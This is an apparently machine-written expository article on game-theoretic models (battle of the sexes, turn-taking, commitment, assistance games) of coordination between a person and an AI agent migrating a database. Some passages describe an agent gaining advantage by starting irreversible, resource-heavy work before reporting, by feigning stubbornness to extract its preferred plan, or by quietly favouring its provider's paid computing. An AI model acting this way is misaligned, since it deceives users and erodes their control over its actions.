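# Coordination between humans and AI partners whose objectives differ

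## Human-AI teams with differing objectives, and the games that model them

Human-AI coordination means fitting a person's choices to those of an AI system so that the two get something done together. Both partners can gain by acting jointly and still prefer different outcomes, as when two co-authors agree that a book needs a single structure but disagree about which one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a small family of models for such cases. Researchers first used these models to study people and now also use them to study AI systems.

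Suppose a person and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) have to move a company's customer records to a new database. They could move everything in one weekend or in batches over a month. Either plan would work, but if the person prepares for the weekend while the agent starts on the batches, their work will not fit together and both efforts will be wasted. The person prefers the weekend plan, but the batch plan is better by whatever standard governs the agent's behaviour.

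Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, start from the same situation between two people, in which a team must pick one project, which needs effort from both members, but each prefers a different one. They mention similar everyday problems, such as dividing unpleasant chores on a camping trip or deciding whose car to take.

### The payoff matrix and its origin

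A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one partner. Each cell in the table below lists the person's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent: first plan | Agent: second plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: first plan** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Person: second plan** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares language models (the systems behind chatbots), uses exactly these payoffs. Saying that an agent "prefers" the second plan means only that its payoffs rank that plan higher, not that the agent has feelings about it. As long as each partner just picks a plan, only the order of the payoffs matters. Osborne (2002) explains in *An introduction to game theory* that a player with payoffs of 10 and 7 prefers the first outcome, but the numbers don't measure how strongly. The size of the gap matters once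 players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. The name comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which a man and a woman choose between a prize fight and a ballet. He prefers the fight and she prefers the ballet, but both care more about going out together. Osborne identifies the same game, without the name or the couple, as an example in John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis, though Guarnieri and Luzzati (2018), in *Some reflections on the “battle of the sexes”*, know of no appearance earlier than Luce and Raiffa's book.

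The alternative name, Bach or Stravinsky, appears in a 1994 textbook by Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein and replaces the couple with two concert-goers whose sex isn't stated. Osborne's reason for it is that such conflicts surely arise no more often between the sexes than within one, and the abbreviation BoS fits both names. Writers on AI have not settled on one name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats "Battle of the Sexes" as the game's former name, while plenty of current work still uses it.

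The zeros in the table are questionable. Guarnieri and Luzzati point out that a man who likes boxing should get something out of the fight even if he goes alone, so they split each payoff into the worth of the event and the worth of company. If company is worth 5, the favourite event 4 and the disliked event nothing, each partner would rather join the other at the disliked event (5) than attend the favourite alone (4), and the coordination problem remains. If company is worth only 3, each does better at the favourite event whatever the other does, and neither has a reason to coordinate. The coordination problem therefore depends on the solo payoff, which is what a player gets from its favourite option without the partner. The table sets this payoff to zero, which suits the database case only if half a migration is worthless to both.

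A table with two options also leaves no room for compromise. Guarnieri and Luzzati add a film that both partners like moderately, and suggest that it could become a focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. The database team might likewise spread the move over two weekends. If a compromise like this works, the two-option table makes agreement look harder than it is.

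### Equilibrium, leaders and followers

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Write a\* for the whole set of choices, a\*₋ᵢ for the choices of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then a\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(a\*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ).

Osborne illustrates the idea with two pedestrians who approach each other on a pavement. If both step to their right, they pass, but if only one switches to the left, they collide. Both stepping right is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both stepping left. The two plans in the table are stable in the same way, which makes the battle of the sexes a coordination game, meaning a game with several stable outcomes that the players reach only if their choices fit together. Miscoordination occurs when their choices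 don't fit together even though a joint outcome better for both was available.

Osborne separates two assumptions behind the definition of Nash equilibrium, that players choose the best action given their beliefs about the others and that those beliefs are correct. The second assumption is the demanding one. In his account, players form their beliefs through long experience of playing the game against many different opponents, and he adds that Nash's theory does not explain how play reaches an equilibrium. A person who meets a newly released AI agent has no such experience, and what they learned from its predecessor may mislead them. So a given pair may never reach an outcome even if it is stable. Whether a pair that does reach it is acting together, in the sense that interests philosophers of joint action, is a separate question.

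In the games so far, both partners choose without seeing each other's choice, but often one moves first. In a leader-follower game, the leader commits to an action, anticipating that the follower will observe it and choose the best response. Economists call the outcome a leader-follower or Stackelberg equilibrium. For example, if the person has booked the weekend and cannot cancel, the agent gets 7 by joining in and 0 by starting on the batches. Luce and Raiffa's man does much the same when he shows a ticket he has already bought for the fight. In Guarnieri and Luzzati's retelling, an announcement without a ticket works only if the woman believes it, and she may resent an arrogant one enough that her payoffs change.

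Partners who meet repeatedly have another way out, turn-taking, in which they alternate between the two preferred outcomes.

### Neighbouring games

In Chicken, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and the first to pull over is "chicken". Each wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes if neither does. Despite their different stories, Chicken and the battle of the sexes are similar because both go well when exactly one player insists. In their version of the battle of the sexes, Romero and Zhang call the two actions "Tough" (insist on one's own project) and "Soft" (accept the other's).

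The two cases differ when both sides give way. Two drivers who both pull over lose little. In the database case, if the person prepares the batches and the agent prepares the weekend, each deferring to the other, the person ends up with 0, just as if both had insisted. Mutual deference therefore doesn't resolve this kind of conflict, which matters for AI systems whose training inclines them to go along with the user.

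The stag hunt differs in that the players agree on the best outcome but can miss it because they doubt each other. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone; the idea goes back to a sentence Rousseau wrote in 1755. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses a version in which each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either therefore averages 2 from the stag and 2.5 from the hare. Game theorists call the stag outcome payoff-dominant and the hare outcome risk-dominant. A person and an AI agent would face a stag hunt if both preferred the weekend plan but each could fall back on a modest task that needs no partner. Doubt about the other could then keep them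 from carrying out the plan.

All these games lie between two extremes that Schelling (1980) described in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pure conflict and pure common interest. His example is Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each choose a station to get off at. If Holmes wins when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting, at whatever station, it is pure common interest. If both gain by meeting but they prefer different stations, the game is a battle of the sexes. Schelling calls games with this mixture of conflict and mutual dependence mixed-motive, and he takes the mixture as the model of bargaining in general.

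He also offers a way to see the mixture. Plot every outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In pure conflict the points lie along a falling line, in pure common interest along a rising one, and a mixed-motive game contains at least one pair of points of each kind. The table above gives three distinct points. The line from (10, 7) to (7, 10) falls, since one partner gains the 3 that the other loses. The line from (0, 0) to either of those points rises. Chicken is mixed too. So, strictly, is the stag hunt, although it lies nearer to common interest because the players agree on the best outcome. (Schelling himself kept the term "coordination game" for perfect agreement. Later authors, Romero and Zhang among them, use it more widely.)

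### Objective, uncertainty and disposition

Suppose the person finds the agent already working on the batches. One explanation is that the agent's objective differs from the person's. A partner's objective is how its payoffs rank the possible joint outcomes. The table shows this case, and the conflict remains even if the agent knows that the person prefers the weekend.

The agent might instead share the person's objective but be unsure what the person wants. If the person prefers the weekend, both partners get 10 from it and 7 from the batches. If the person prefers the batches, the numbers swap. The agent doesn't know which case applies, but it can simply ask, because the person has no motive to answer falsely. In the battle of the sexes, the person does have a motive, and might exaggerate the dangers of moving records in batches. Schelling therefore counts a game as one of pure common interest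 only if the players can see that their preferences coincide. Without that assurance, they can come into conflict over the information they give each other.

An agent may also share the person's objective and know what the person wants, but have a disposition that makes coordination difficult. A disposition is a standing tendency to play a certain way, such as insisting, yielding or taking turns, whatever the objective. For example, an agent might never revise a plan once it has begun. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for running games between language-model agents, builds on this distinction between disposition and objective. In its battle of the sexes game, the experimenters give the agents personalities, and vary both these and each agent's knowledge of the other's personality separately from the payoffs.

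A single round of play cannot show why an agent chooses the batches. It may score higher on them, may have guessed wrongly about what the person prefers, or may just pick the second option on a list. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* checks for this last possibility with a transposed version of the game, in which the first option pays 7 and 10 and the second pays 10 and 7. A player that switches options to keep its own 10 is responding to payoffs, while one that stays with the same label is responding to something else. Telling the agent what the person prefers would similarly test for uncertainty. If its choice then changes, ignorance of that preference was at least part of the reason.

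### What an AI system's objective can be

Experimenters usually create payoffs for human subjects by paying them money. Osborne notes that people may also care about what others earn, in which case the money offered does not capture their real objective. One of his exercises, set for a different game, gives each player the payoff mᵢ + αmⱼ, where mᵢ is the player's own money, mⱼ is the other player's, and α is the weight on the other's. If the agent in the table has a payoff of this form, and the two partners' payoffs are comparable, the person's favourite plan is worth 7 + 10α to the agent and its own favourite is worth 10 + 7α, a difference of 3(1 − α). At α = 0 the conflict remains in full. At α = 1 both plans are worth 17 and the agent has no favourite. Conflict of objectives is therefore a matter of degree, and the payoffs in the table determine that degree only if the player responds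 to nothing else.

A programmer can write the payoff into the code of some robots and learning algorithms, which then act to maximise it. Anyone who reads the code can see the objective.

The objectives of language models are harder to infer. Training gives these models tendencies, such as agreeing or splitting things equally, that can act like an objective even though nobody specified one for the game. These tendencies can differ between products and between versions of the same product. An operator can then add another objective in the prompt, for example by writing that the agent earns 10 points from the second plan. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues have such models play two-by-two games with one another and with people. Experiments of this kind present the payoff matrix as text, so a model's choice reflects both the stated payoffs and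 the tendencies left by training. Additional information in the prompt can also shift these models' play fairly easily, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, so inferring a fixed objective from a few rounds is risky.

Finally, the firm that provides the agent has its own interests. If a month of batches uses more of the provider's paid computing time than a weekend does, an agent that leans towards the batches serves the provider, even if no instructions visible to the user refer to money. Osborne gives a similar human example, in which two merging firms must adopt one computer technology and each prefers the one it already uses. The user of a commercial agent may be in the position of one of those firms without knowing that another party has a stake in the choice. The different sources of an objective can also conflict within a single agent. For example, an operator may instruct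 an agent to hold out for the batches when its training inclines it to give in as soon as the person objects.

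## What theory predicts when both partners choose at once

In the database case, suppose the person and the agent start work at the same time, neither knowing which plan the other has picked. If they pick the same plan, the partner who prefers it gets a payoff of 10 and the other gets 7. If they pick different plans, both get nothing. Game theorists call the two matching outcomes pure equilibria because neither player randomises.

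### The mixed equilibrium

In a third equilibrium, both partners choose at random. If the person picks the weekend with probability p, the agent expects 7p from the weekend and 10(1 − p) from the batches. If one of these were larger, the agent would always choose that option, so it randomises only if they are equal. Solving 7p = 10(1 − p) gives p = 10/17, or about 59%. By the same calculation with the roles reversed, the agent picks the batches with probability 10/17.

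The pair matches when exactly one partner insists on its favourite. The chance that the person insists and the agent yields is 10/17 × 7/17 = 70/289, and the reverse is equally likely, so they match with probability 140/289, or 48.4%. Both insist 34.6% of the time, and both yield 17.0% of the time. Each partner's expected payoff is 70/17, or 4.12, which is less than the 7 it would get by yielding to a partner who was sure to insist.

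The calculation works for any payoffs a (from one's own favourite plan) and b (from the partner's), with a at least as large as b. Each partner insists with probability a/(a + b), so they match with probability 2ab/(a + b)². Each expects ab/(a + b), which is less than b. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, call the ratio a/b the degree of conflict. The probability of insisting depends only on this ratio, so doubling every payoff would not change it.

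| Payoffs a and b | Chance of insisting | Match rate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5.00 |
| 10 and 7 | 58.8% | 48.4% | 4.12 |
| 10 and 5 | 66.7% | 44.4% | 3.33 |
| 10 and 1 | 90.9% | 16.5% | 0.91 |

In the first row, the partners have no conflict, yet they match only half the time. With payoffs of 10 and 7, conflict lowers the match rate by less than two percentage points. Most of the failure therefore comes from neither partner knowing which plan the other will pick, and conflict adds much to it only when the payoffs are very unequal.

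### Why the mixed equilibrium is not a forecast

The match rates in the table hold for one equilibrium, and a real pair may do better or worse. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, gives the usual reason for focusing on that equilibrium. A pure equilibrium gives only one player its favourite outcome, and players who cannot tell their roles apart have no basis for deciding which player that should be. But a person and an AI agent can tell their roles apart and might both follow a rule such as "the person's preference decides", so the argument is weaker for them.

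The mixed equilibrium is also odd because each partner's odds depend on the other's payoffs. Suppose an operator raises the agent's payoff for the batches from 10 to 20. In the new equilibrium, the agent insists as often as before, even though it values the batches more. The person now insists with probability 20/27, or 74%, because those odds keep the agent indifferent between its two plans. Neither partner has a positive reason to choose its equilibrium odds over any others, since both plans are worth the same to it.

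Crawford prefers a model of how people think when they have no experience of a game. Some players assume that their partner picks at random, so they choose their own favourite. Others expect their partner to do this, so they yield. If half the population is of each type, half of all random pairs contain one of each, and the match rate is 50%. In Crawford's example, where the payoffs are 2 and 1, the mixed equilibrium gives a match rate of 44.4%. The two models also differ on how conflict between the partners' preferences affects the match rate. Players who assume that their partner picks at random choose their own favourite whether the payoffs are 10 and 7 or 10 and 1, so the match rate stays the same if the shares of the two types do.

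Crawford reports that first-time players' choices are fairly close to the mixed equilibrium overall but deviate from it systematically. Romero and Zhang found no evidence that their subjects used the mixed equilibrium in repeated play.

### When a partner can manage alone

So far, a partner who pursues its favourite plan alone has got a payoff of 0. We now assume it gets a solo payoff d instead, as when half a migration is worth something to whoever carried it out. If both partners yield, each pursues the plan it likes less alone and still gets 0.

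| | Agent: weekend | Agent: batches |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: weekend** | 10, 7 | d, d |
| **Person: batches** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both choosing the weekend remains an equilibrium only if the agent prefers 7 to its solo payoff. Likewise, whether both choosing the batches remains an equilibrium depends on the person's solo payoff, which may differ from the agent's.

If d is below 7 for both partners, both joint plans are still equilibria, but coordination gets harder. In the mixed equilibrium, each partner insists with probability 10/(17 − d). At d = 3 this is 71%, and the match rate falls to 41%. At d = 6 the partners insist 91% of the time and match only 17% of the time, about as rarely as when the payoffs were 10 and 1 with no fallback. Even so, their expected payoffs rise from 4.12 at d = 0 to 6.36 at d = 6, because they lose less when they fail to match.

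Suppose next that only the agent's solo payoff exceeds 7. The agent then does better with the batches whatever the person does. If the person joins in, the agent gets 10 instead of 0, and if the person works on the weekend plan, the agent gets more than 7 by staying away. A person who knows this will join in, since 7 beats their own solo payoff. The agent's favourite is now the only equilibrium. The agent doesn't have to move first or be stubborn to get this outcome, because it does well enough working alone. An operator who gives the agent partial credit for unfinished migrations could create this advantage without meaning to.

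If d, the payoff from working alone, exceeds 7 for both partners, each insists on their preferred plan and they separate. At d = 8, separating is not miscoordination in a single round, because neither joint plan gives both partners more than 8. Over many rounds, however, they could average 8.5 each by alternating between the two joint plans. The same holds for any d between 7 and 8.5. Above 8.5, both partners do better working alone.

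Guarnieri and Luzzati's couple fall into this range when company is worth 3 and the favourite event is worth 4. If they alternated between the two events together, each would get 7 one time and 3 the next, an average of 5, compared with 4 from going to their favourite alone.

### Taking turns

Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that players who met repeatedly would settle into alternation after some "preliminary jockeying", even if they could not talk. Alternation is stable when d is below 7. Suppose both partners intend to follow the weekend plan in odd rounds and the batch plan in even rounds, whatever has happened before. A partner who departs from this in one round does not change the other's later choices, so it affects only that round's payoff, and matching the other is already its best reply in that round.

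The same argument holds whichever equilibrium the partners play in each round, so any sequence of one-round equilibria is an equilibrium of the repeated game, even if both players know which round is last. They might play the person's favourite three times for every time they play the agent's, or play it every time. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, note that players can divide the total payoff in many ways between these two extremes by varying how many rounds in a row they play each equilibrium. They conclude that equilibrium alone explains little about why people alternate. Standard models of learning also explain little, because players who respond to their partner's average past behaviour, or repeat whatever has worked well, settle into a single one-round equilibrium that gives one partner its favourite every time.

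A pair that wants to alternate still has to settle who goes first. Lau and Mui's 2005 paper considers players who must settle this through their moves alone. Each insists or yields at random until exactly one of them insists, and from then on each copies what the other did in the previous round. If a payoff in the next round counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9), their formula gives each partner in the 10/7 game a 0.525 probability of insisting at first, compared with 0.588 when the game is played only once. The probability is lower because players who know that their own turn comes next have less reason to insist on going first. The first match comes in the second round on average, and each partner's discounted average payoff is 7.72 a round. Longer turns make going first more valuable, and Lau and Mui prove that turns of a single round give the highest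 payoffs among turns of equal length.

In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2011) show that more conflict always lengthens the delay before turn-taking begins in the battle of the sexes, but not always in Chicken. When a collision in Chicken is bad enough, players insist less than half the time, and both give way too often. A larger prize for insisting then brings them closer to insisting half the time, when it is most likely that one insists and the other gives way.

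At d = 8, turn-taking is more fragile because the turns are no longer one-round equilibria. A partner whose turn it is to yield gets 7 but could get 8 by insisting. If both know which round is the last, the yielding partner will insist in that round. Both foresee this, so neither will yield in the round before in the hope of a good final turn, and the same reasoning rules out yielding in every earlier round.

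If the end is uncertain, yielding lowers the payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, when the partner's turn to yield gives 10 instead of 8. Yielding is worthwhile only if the next round counts for more than half as much as the present one. The 2011 paper's general formula, in the symbols used here, requires the discount factor to exceed (d − b)/(a − d), which is 1/2 at d = 8 and 0.875 at d = 8.4. An AI agent whose objective covers only the current task gives the next round no weight. It would refuse to yield at d = 8, though it could still take turns when d is below 7.

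In a related game, the Battle of the Exes, players compete for two unequal rewards, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), alternation is again the pattern that combines full efficiency with equal access.

All of this assumes that the partners agree on how to divide turns fairly. In one of Romero and Zhang's games, the first player earns 20 from their favourite outcome, the second earns 10 from theirs, and whoever yields gets 0. Maximising the total means playing the first player's favourite every time. Equal payoffs require one turn for the first player and two for the second, whereas equal opportunity requires strict alternation. Each rule gives a sequence of one-round equilibria, so neither player gains by deviating while the other follows the rule. The equal-payoff rule is harder to apply between a person and an AI agent, because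 there may be no known way to compare the agent's score with the person's satisfaction.

### A shared coin flip

Partners who meet only once cannot take turns, but they can get the same average by flipping a coin that both can see. They follow the weekend plan on heads and the batch plan on tails. Their choices always match, and before the flip each expects 8.5, compared with 4.12 if they randomise separately. The disappointed partner still follows the result, because following it gives 7 and deviating gives 0. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A calendar would work as well as a coin, provided that both partners can read it and neither controls it. If the agent flips a coin inside its own software and announces the result, the person has to trust the agent.

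The coin does not solve the problem at d = 8. Both partners would agree to it beforehand, because its expected payoff of 8.5 is higher than the solo payoff of 8, but the loser would take the 8 instead of yielding for 7. Only a binding agreement could hold the loser to the coin's result. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a similar example with two hot-dog vendors, who choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If they could bind themselves to a fair coin flip that sends one of them to the airport each day, they would expect $420 and $140.

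### Splitting a game into common and opposed parts

Kalai and Kalai also offer a way to measure how much of a game is conflict. For each outcome, take the average of the two payoffs as the common part. What remains is the opposed part, in which one partner's gain is the other's loss. With payoff matrices A and B for the two players, the split is

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

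For the 10/7 game without solo payoffs, this gives the following.

| Outcome | Common part for each | Opposed part: person, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the weekend | 8.5 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| Both choose the batches | 8.5 | −1.5, +1.5 |
| Plans differ | 0 | 0, 0 |

The common part of a match, c, is more than five times the size of the opposed part, e, where a = c + e and b = c − e. The match rate in the mixed equilibrium is ½(1 − (e/c)²). Because e/c is squared, a small conflict hardly affects the match rate.

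Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a division of the gains when the players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each player first receives the largest available common payoff. If one player could secure an advantage by playing the opposed part as a separate game, that amount is then added to its share and subtracted from the other's. In the 10/7 game neither can secure an advantage, so each ends up with 8.5, and whoever gets its favourite plan pays the other 1.5. If the agent has a solo payoff of 2 and the person has none, the agent can secure an advantage of 1, and the division becomes 7.5 for the person and 9.5 for the agent. At a solo payoff of 3 the agent's share reaches the full 10. Where side payments are possible, a solo payoff therefore increases a partner's share well before it is large enough to remove the other's favourite plan from the equilibria.

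The proposal is meant for an arbitrator. A longer version, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), does not claim that it describes how people behave. The proposal also requires both partners' payoffs to be on a single scale, such as money, and an AI agent's payoffs may have no such scale. Multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten leaves its ranking of the outcomes and all the equilibria unchanged. But it changes the common part from 8.5 for both plans to 40 for the weekend and 53.5 for the batches, which makes the batches look better for the pair. The split therefore measures conflict between a person and an agent only if someone has justified an exchange rate between their payoffs.

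### Nearly shared objectives

Suppose such a common scale exists and the two objectives are close, meaning that each outcome has a common payoff u and each partner's own payoff is always within k of it. If changing from outcome x to outcome y does not hurt one partner, how much can the other lose?

Say that the change leaves the person at least as well off. The person's payoffs lie within k of u at both outcomes, so u itself can fall by at most 2k. The agent's payoffs also lie within k of u at both outcomes, which allows its payoff to fall by up to 2k more than u does. In symbols:

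u(y) ≥ u(x) − 2k, and therefore u_agent(y) ≥ u(y) − k ≥ u(x) − 3k ≥ u_agent(x) − 4k.

The agent loses at most 4k. If the person gains an amount g from the change, then by the same steps the agent loses at most 4k − g. In the 10/7 game k is 1.5, so the general limit is 6. Moving from the batches to the weekend gives the person 3 more, which lowers the limit to 3, exactly what the agent loses. The agent can also lose the full 4k. With k still at 1.5, the person might get 8.5 from either x or y while the agent's payoff falls from 11.5 to 5.5.

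The bound is somewhat reassuring when partners' objectives differ slightly, since a change that suits one of them cannot be very bad for the other. But it applies only to changes that leave at least one partner no worse off, and miscoordination usually hurts both. When the partners choose different plans in the 10/7 game, both lose the common 8.5, and making their objectives more similar does not reduce that loss. Even at k = 0, where both plans are worth 8.5 to both partners, they choose different plans half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

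Identical objectives do not guarantee that the partners reach the better equilibrium either. If the weekend is worth 10 to both partners and the batches are worth 7 to both, both choosing the batches is still an equilibrium, because a partner who switches alone gets nothing. The bound limits the agent's loss if both switch to the weekend, and here the agent would gain, but neither fact ensures that they switch.

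The game theorist Robert Aumann describes a circularity in which each player will play its part of an equilibrium only if it believes the other will too. In his view, the equilibrium makes sense once each player knows, for some specified reason, what the other will do. Similar objectives do not provide that reason when several outcomes are stable, but a history of play with the same partner might, as might one partner's visible commitment to a plan.

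## What theory predicts when one partner leads

A visible commitment gives the other partner a reason to expect one plan over the other. Once the agent sees that the person has booked the weekend and cannot cancel, it joins in, because it gets 7 by joining and 0 otherwise. If the person had committed to the batches instead, the agent would have joined there too, but the person would have got only 7. The person foresees both replies and books the weekend, which gives the person 10 and the agent 7. If the agent commits first, it gets 10 and the person gets 7.

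The follower gets the smaller share but still does better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each partner expects only 4.12. A shared coin flip would give the follower more, 8.5 on average, but both partners have to agree to it, while a leader can act alone.

The booking has to be binding. If the person could still cancel it after the agent started on the batches, the person would do so and help with them, for a payoff of 7 instead of 0. An agent that expected this would start on the batches. Even a binding booking fails if the agent would get more than 7 by working alone.

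### When leading is an advantage

Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) covers two-player games in which the leader can commit to fixed odds as well as to a definite action. It proves that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs when both players choose at once. The 10/7 game shows why. If the person commits to choosing the weekend with probability 10/17, the mixed-equilibrium odds, the agent is indifferent. Raising that probability slightly makes the weekend strictly better for the agent, so the agent always picks it and the person expects about 5.9. Committing fully to the weekend raises this to 10. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, so a person leading several agents cannot rely on them.

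In the 10/7 game, leading only selects an equilibrium that already existed. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, proved something more general. Outside games with certain ties, a leader whose best commitment is a definite action ends up at a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. To do better than every such equilibrium, the leader has to commit to odds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage of commitment with this game:

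| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from up than from down, whatever the follower does. When both choose at once, the leader plays up, the follower plays left, and each gets 1. A leader who commits to down gets 2, because the follower then prefers right. A leader who commits to choosing at random, with the probability of down just over one half, gets almost 2.5 on average. But once the follower has chosen right, the leader would gain by switching to up, so these commitments work only if the leader cannot undo them.

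Leading can also be a disadvantage. In the version of Schelling's train story where Moriarty wins by choosing the same station as Holmes, Holmes loses if Moriarty sees him get off first. If Holmes privately flips a coin to choose between two stations, he escapes half the time. Von Stengel and Zamir's leader avoids this disadvantage by revealing only the odds. Price competition is a milder case, because a firm that posts its price first lets its rival undercut it. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2003) shows that in a class of symmetric two-firm games, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would if both firms chose simultaneously, so either both firms want to move second or both want to move first.

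### How leadership fails

In the 10/7 game both partners want to lead, so they face the original coordination problem again when settling who leads. If the person makes a booking that cannot be cancelled while the agent irrevocably starts on the batches, both get 0.

Suppose each partner decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to its favourite plan or wait. If only one commits, the other follows. If both wait, they play the original game and expect 4.12 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.46. Both commit, and so fail to match, 21% of the time. The pair matches 64% of the time, compared with 48% when neither can commit. The chance to commit raises each partner's expected payoff from 4.12 to 5.43, which is still less than the 7 that a follower gets.

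Leonardos and Melolidakis discuss attempts to derive the order of moves from the game itself and think nobody has settled the question. When a person works with an AI agent, the design of the software often determines who moves first. A product that requires approval before each step lets the person lead, while one that reports its work afterwards lets the agent lead.

Waiting can also fail. A partner who fears a clash may prefer a safe payoff of 7 to competing for 10, and if both partners reason this way, neither starts. For example, the agent asks which plan to use, the person says either is fine, and nobody moves the records. An agent that always defers doesn't cause this problem if the person is willing to lead, just as a car that always brakes lets pedestrians go first.

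A commitment also has no effect if the follower doesn't learn of it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight errors in what the follower sees can remove the leader's advantage. In Conitzer's game, suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's row that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader plays down will treat a report of "up" as an error and choose right regardless. The leader can then get 3 by playing up, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one from simultaneous play, where each gets 1. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) reaches a similar result for many standard games when looking slightly lowers the follower's payoff.

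The 10/7 game is less fragile because the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium there, and it remains one when the report can be wrong. There is also still an equilibrium in which the agent ignores the report and both choose the batches. But the agent would ignore a good report only if it had been almost certain beforehand that the person would not book the weekend. It joins the weekend plan if it thinks the probability that the person has booked the weekend is above 10/17. After a report of a weekend booking that is right 99% of the time, the agent's estimate stays below 10/17 only if it had initially put the probability below 1.4%.

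Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied to Bagwell that if players can randomise, there is also an equilibrium whose outcome approaches the leader's preferred one as the errors vanish. Huck and Müller describe this reply in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998). Their experiment, in which students played a game like Conitzer's, favoured the reply over Bagwell's prediction.

Some leaders can rule out certain actions but cannot commit to a single one. An agent might rule out the coming weekend for the batches without fixing a date. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that some forms of partial commitment leave the leader worse off than in any equilibrium where both partners choose simultaneously.

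The leader may also misjudge the follower. Let q be the probability that the follower goes along with the leader's favourite plan, and assume that the follower always joins if the leader yields. With a solo payoff of 0, insisting is worth 10q to the leader and yielding is worth 7, so insisting is better only if q is above 0.7. If the leader has a solo payoff s below 7, the threshold falls to (7 − s)/(10 − s), which is 0.57 at s = 3 and 0.25 at s = 6. In simultaneous play with no solo payoffs, insisting is better if the partner yields more than 41% of the time. This threshold is lower because yielding can also fail, when both partners yield.

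A follower may refuse because it can manage alone, because it never revises a plan, or because it resents the leader. In one round of Huck and Müller's experiment without errors, 2 of 17 followers gave up money to punish a leader who had claimed the larger share. Since the leader can't observe q directly, a follower gains by appearing stubborn. An agent that convinces the person it will refuse four times in ten gets the batches without ever refusing.

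### A person or an AI system as leader

Huck and Müller credit Schelling with the point that a commitment is useful only if the leader cannot reverse it and the other player reliably learns of it. A person can usually meet the first condition more easily than an AI agent can, by signing a contract, paying a deposit or withholding the agent's access to the database. People can often rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it, so its announcement that it will run the batches regardless may not be very credible.

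AI systems can still commit in ways that people cannot. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that developers can program an agent's objective or have it learned from data. A developer could also make a plan or a refusal a fixed rule in every copy of a product, and a single customer could not change it. An agent can also lead by acting quickly. Suppose it has started on the batches by the time the person looks, and that stopping the work and switching to the weekend would reduce the person's payoff by c. The person then gets 10 − c by switching and 7 by going along, so the person has reason to go along only if c is more than 3.

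The person also tends to be better suited to lead because the person's actions are easier to observe. An agent connected to the company's calendar can check a booking with almost no effort, while a person may have to read a long log to find out what the agent has done. The person often cannot check the agent's rule in advance either, unless the agent is a simple program with readable code.

The partner that manages to commit gets the larger share, and the payoffs allow this to be either the person or the agent. A user who can make a visible booking has the advantage over an agent that has to ask first. But the agent may have the advantage if, before reporting, it can do work that uses a lot of resources and is hard to reverse. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond when a machine leads.

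### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share an objective because both receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) set out the model. The AI system learns about these preferences from what the person does, and the person may act partly to teach it.

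In the database case with shared payoffs of 10 and 7, suppose the agent thinks the person prefers the weekend with probability r. If it follows the plan the person more likely prefers, it expects 10 − 3 × min(r, 1 − r). If it asks first, it expects 10 minus any loss from asking. Asking therefore gives a higher expected payoff if that loss is below 1.5 at r = 0.5, or below 0.3 at r = 0.9.

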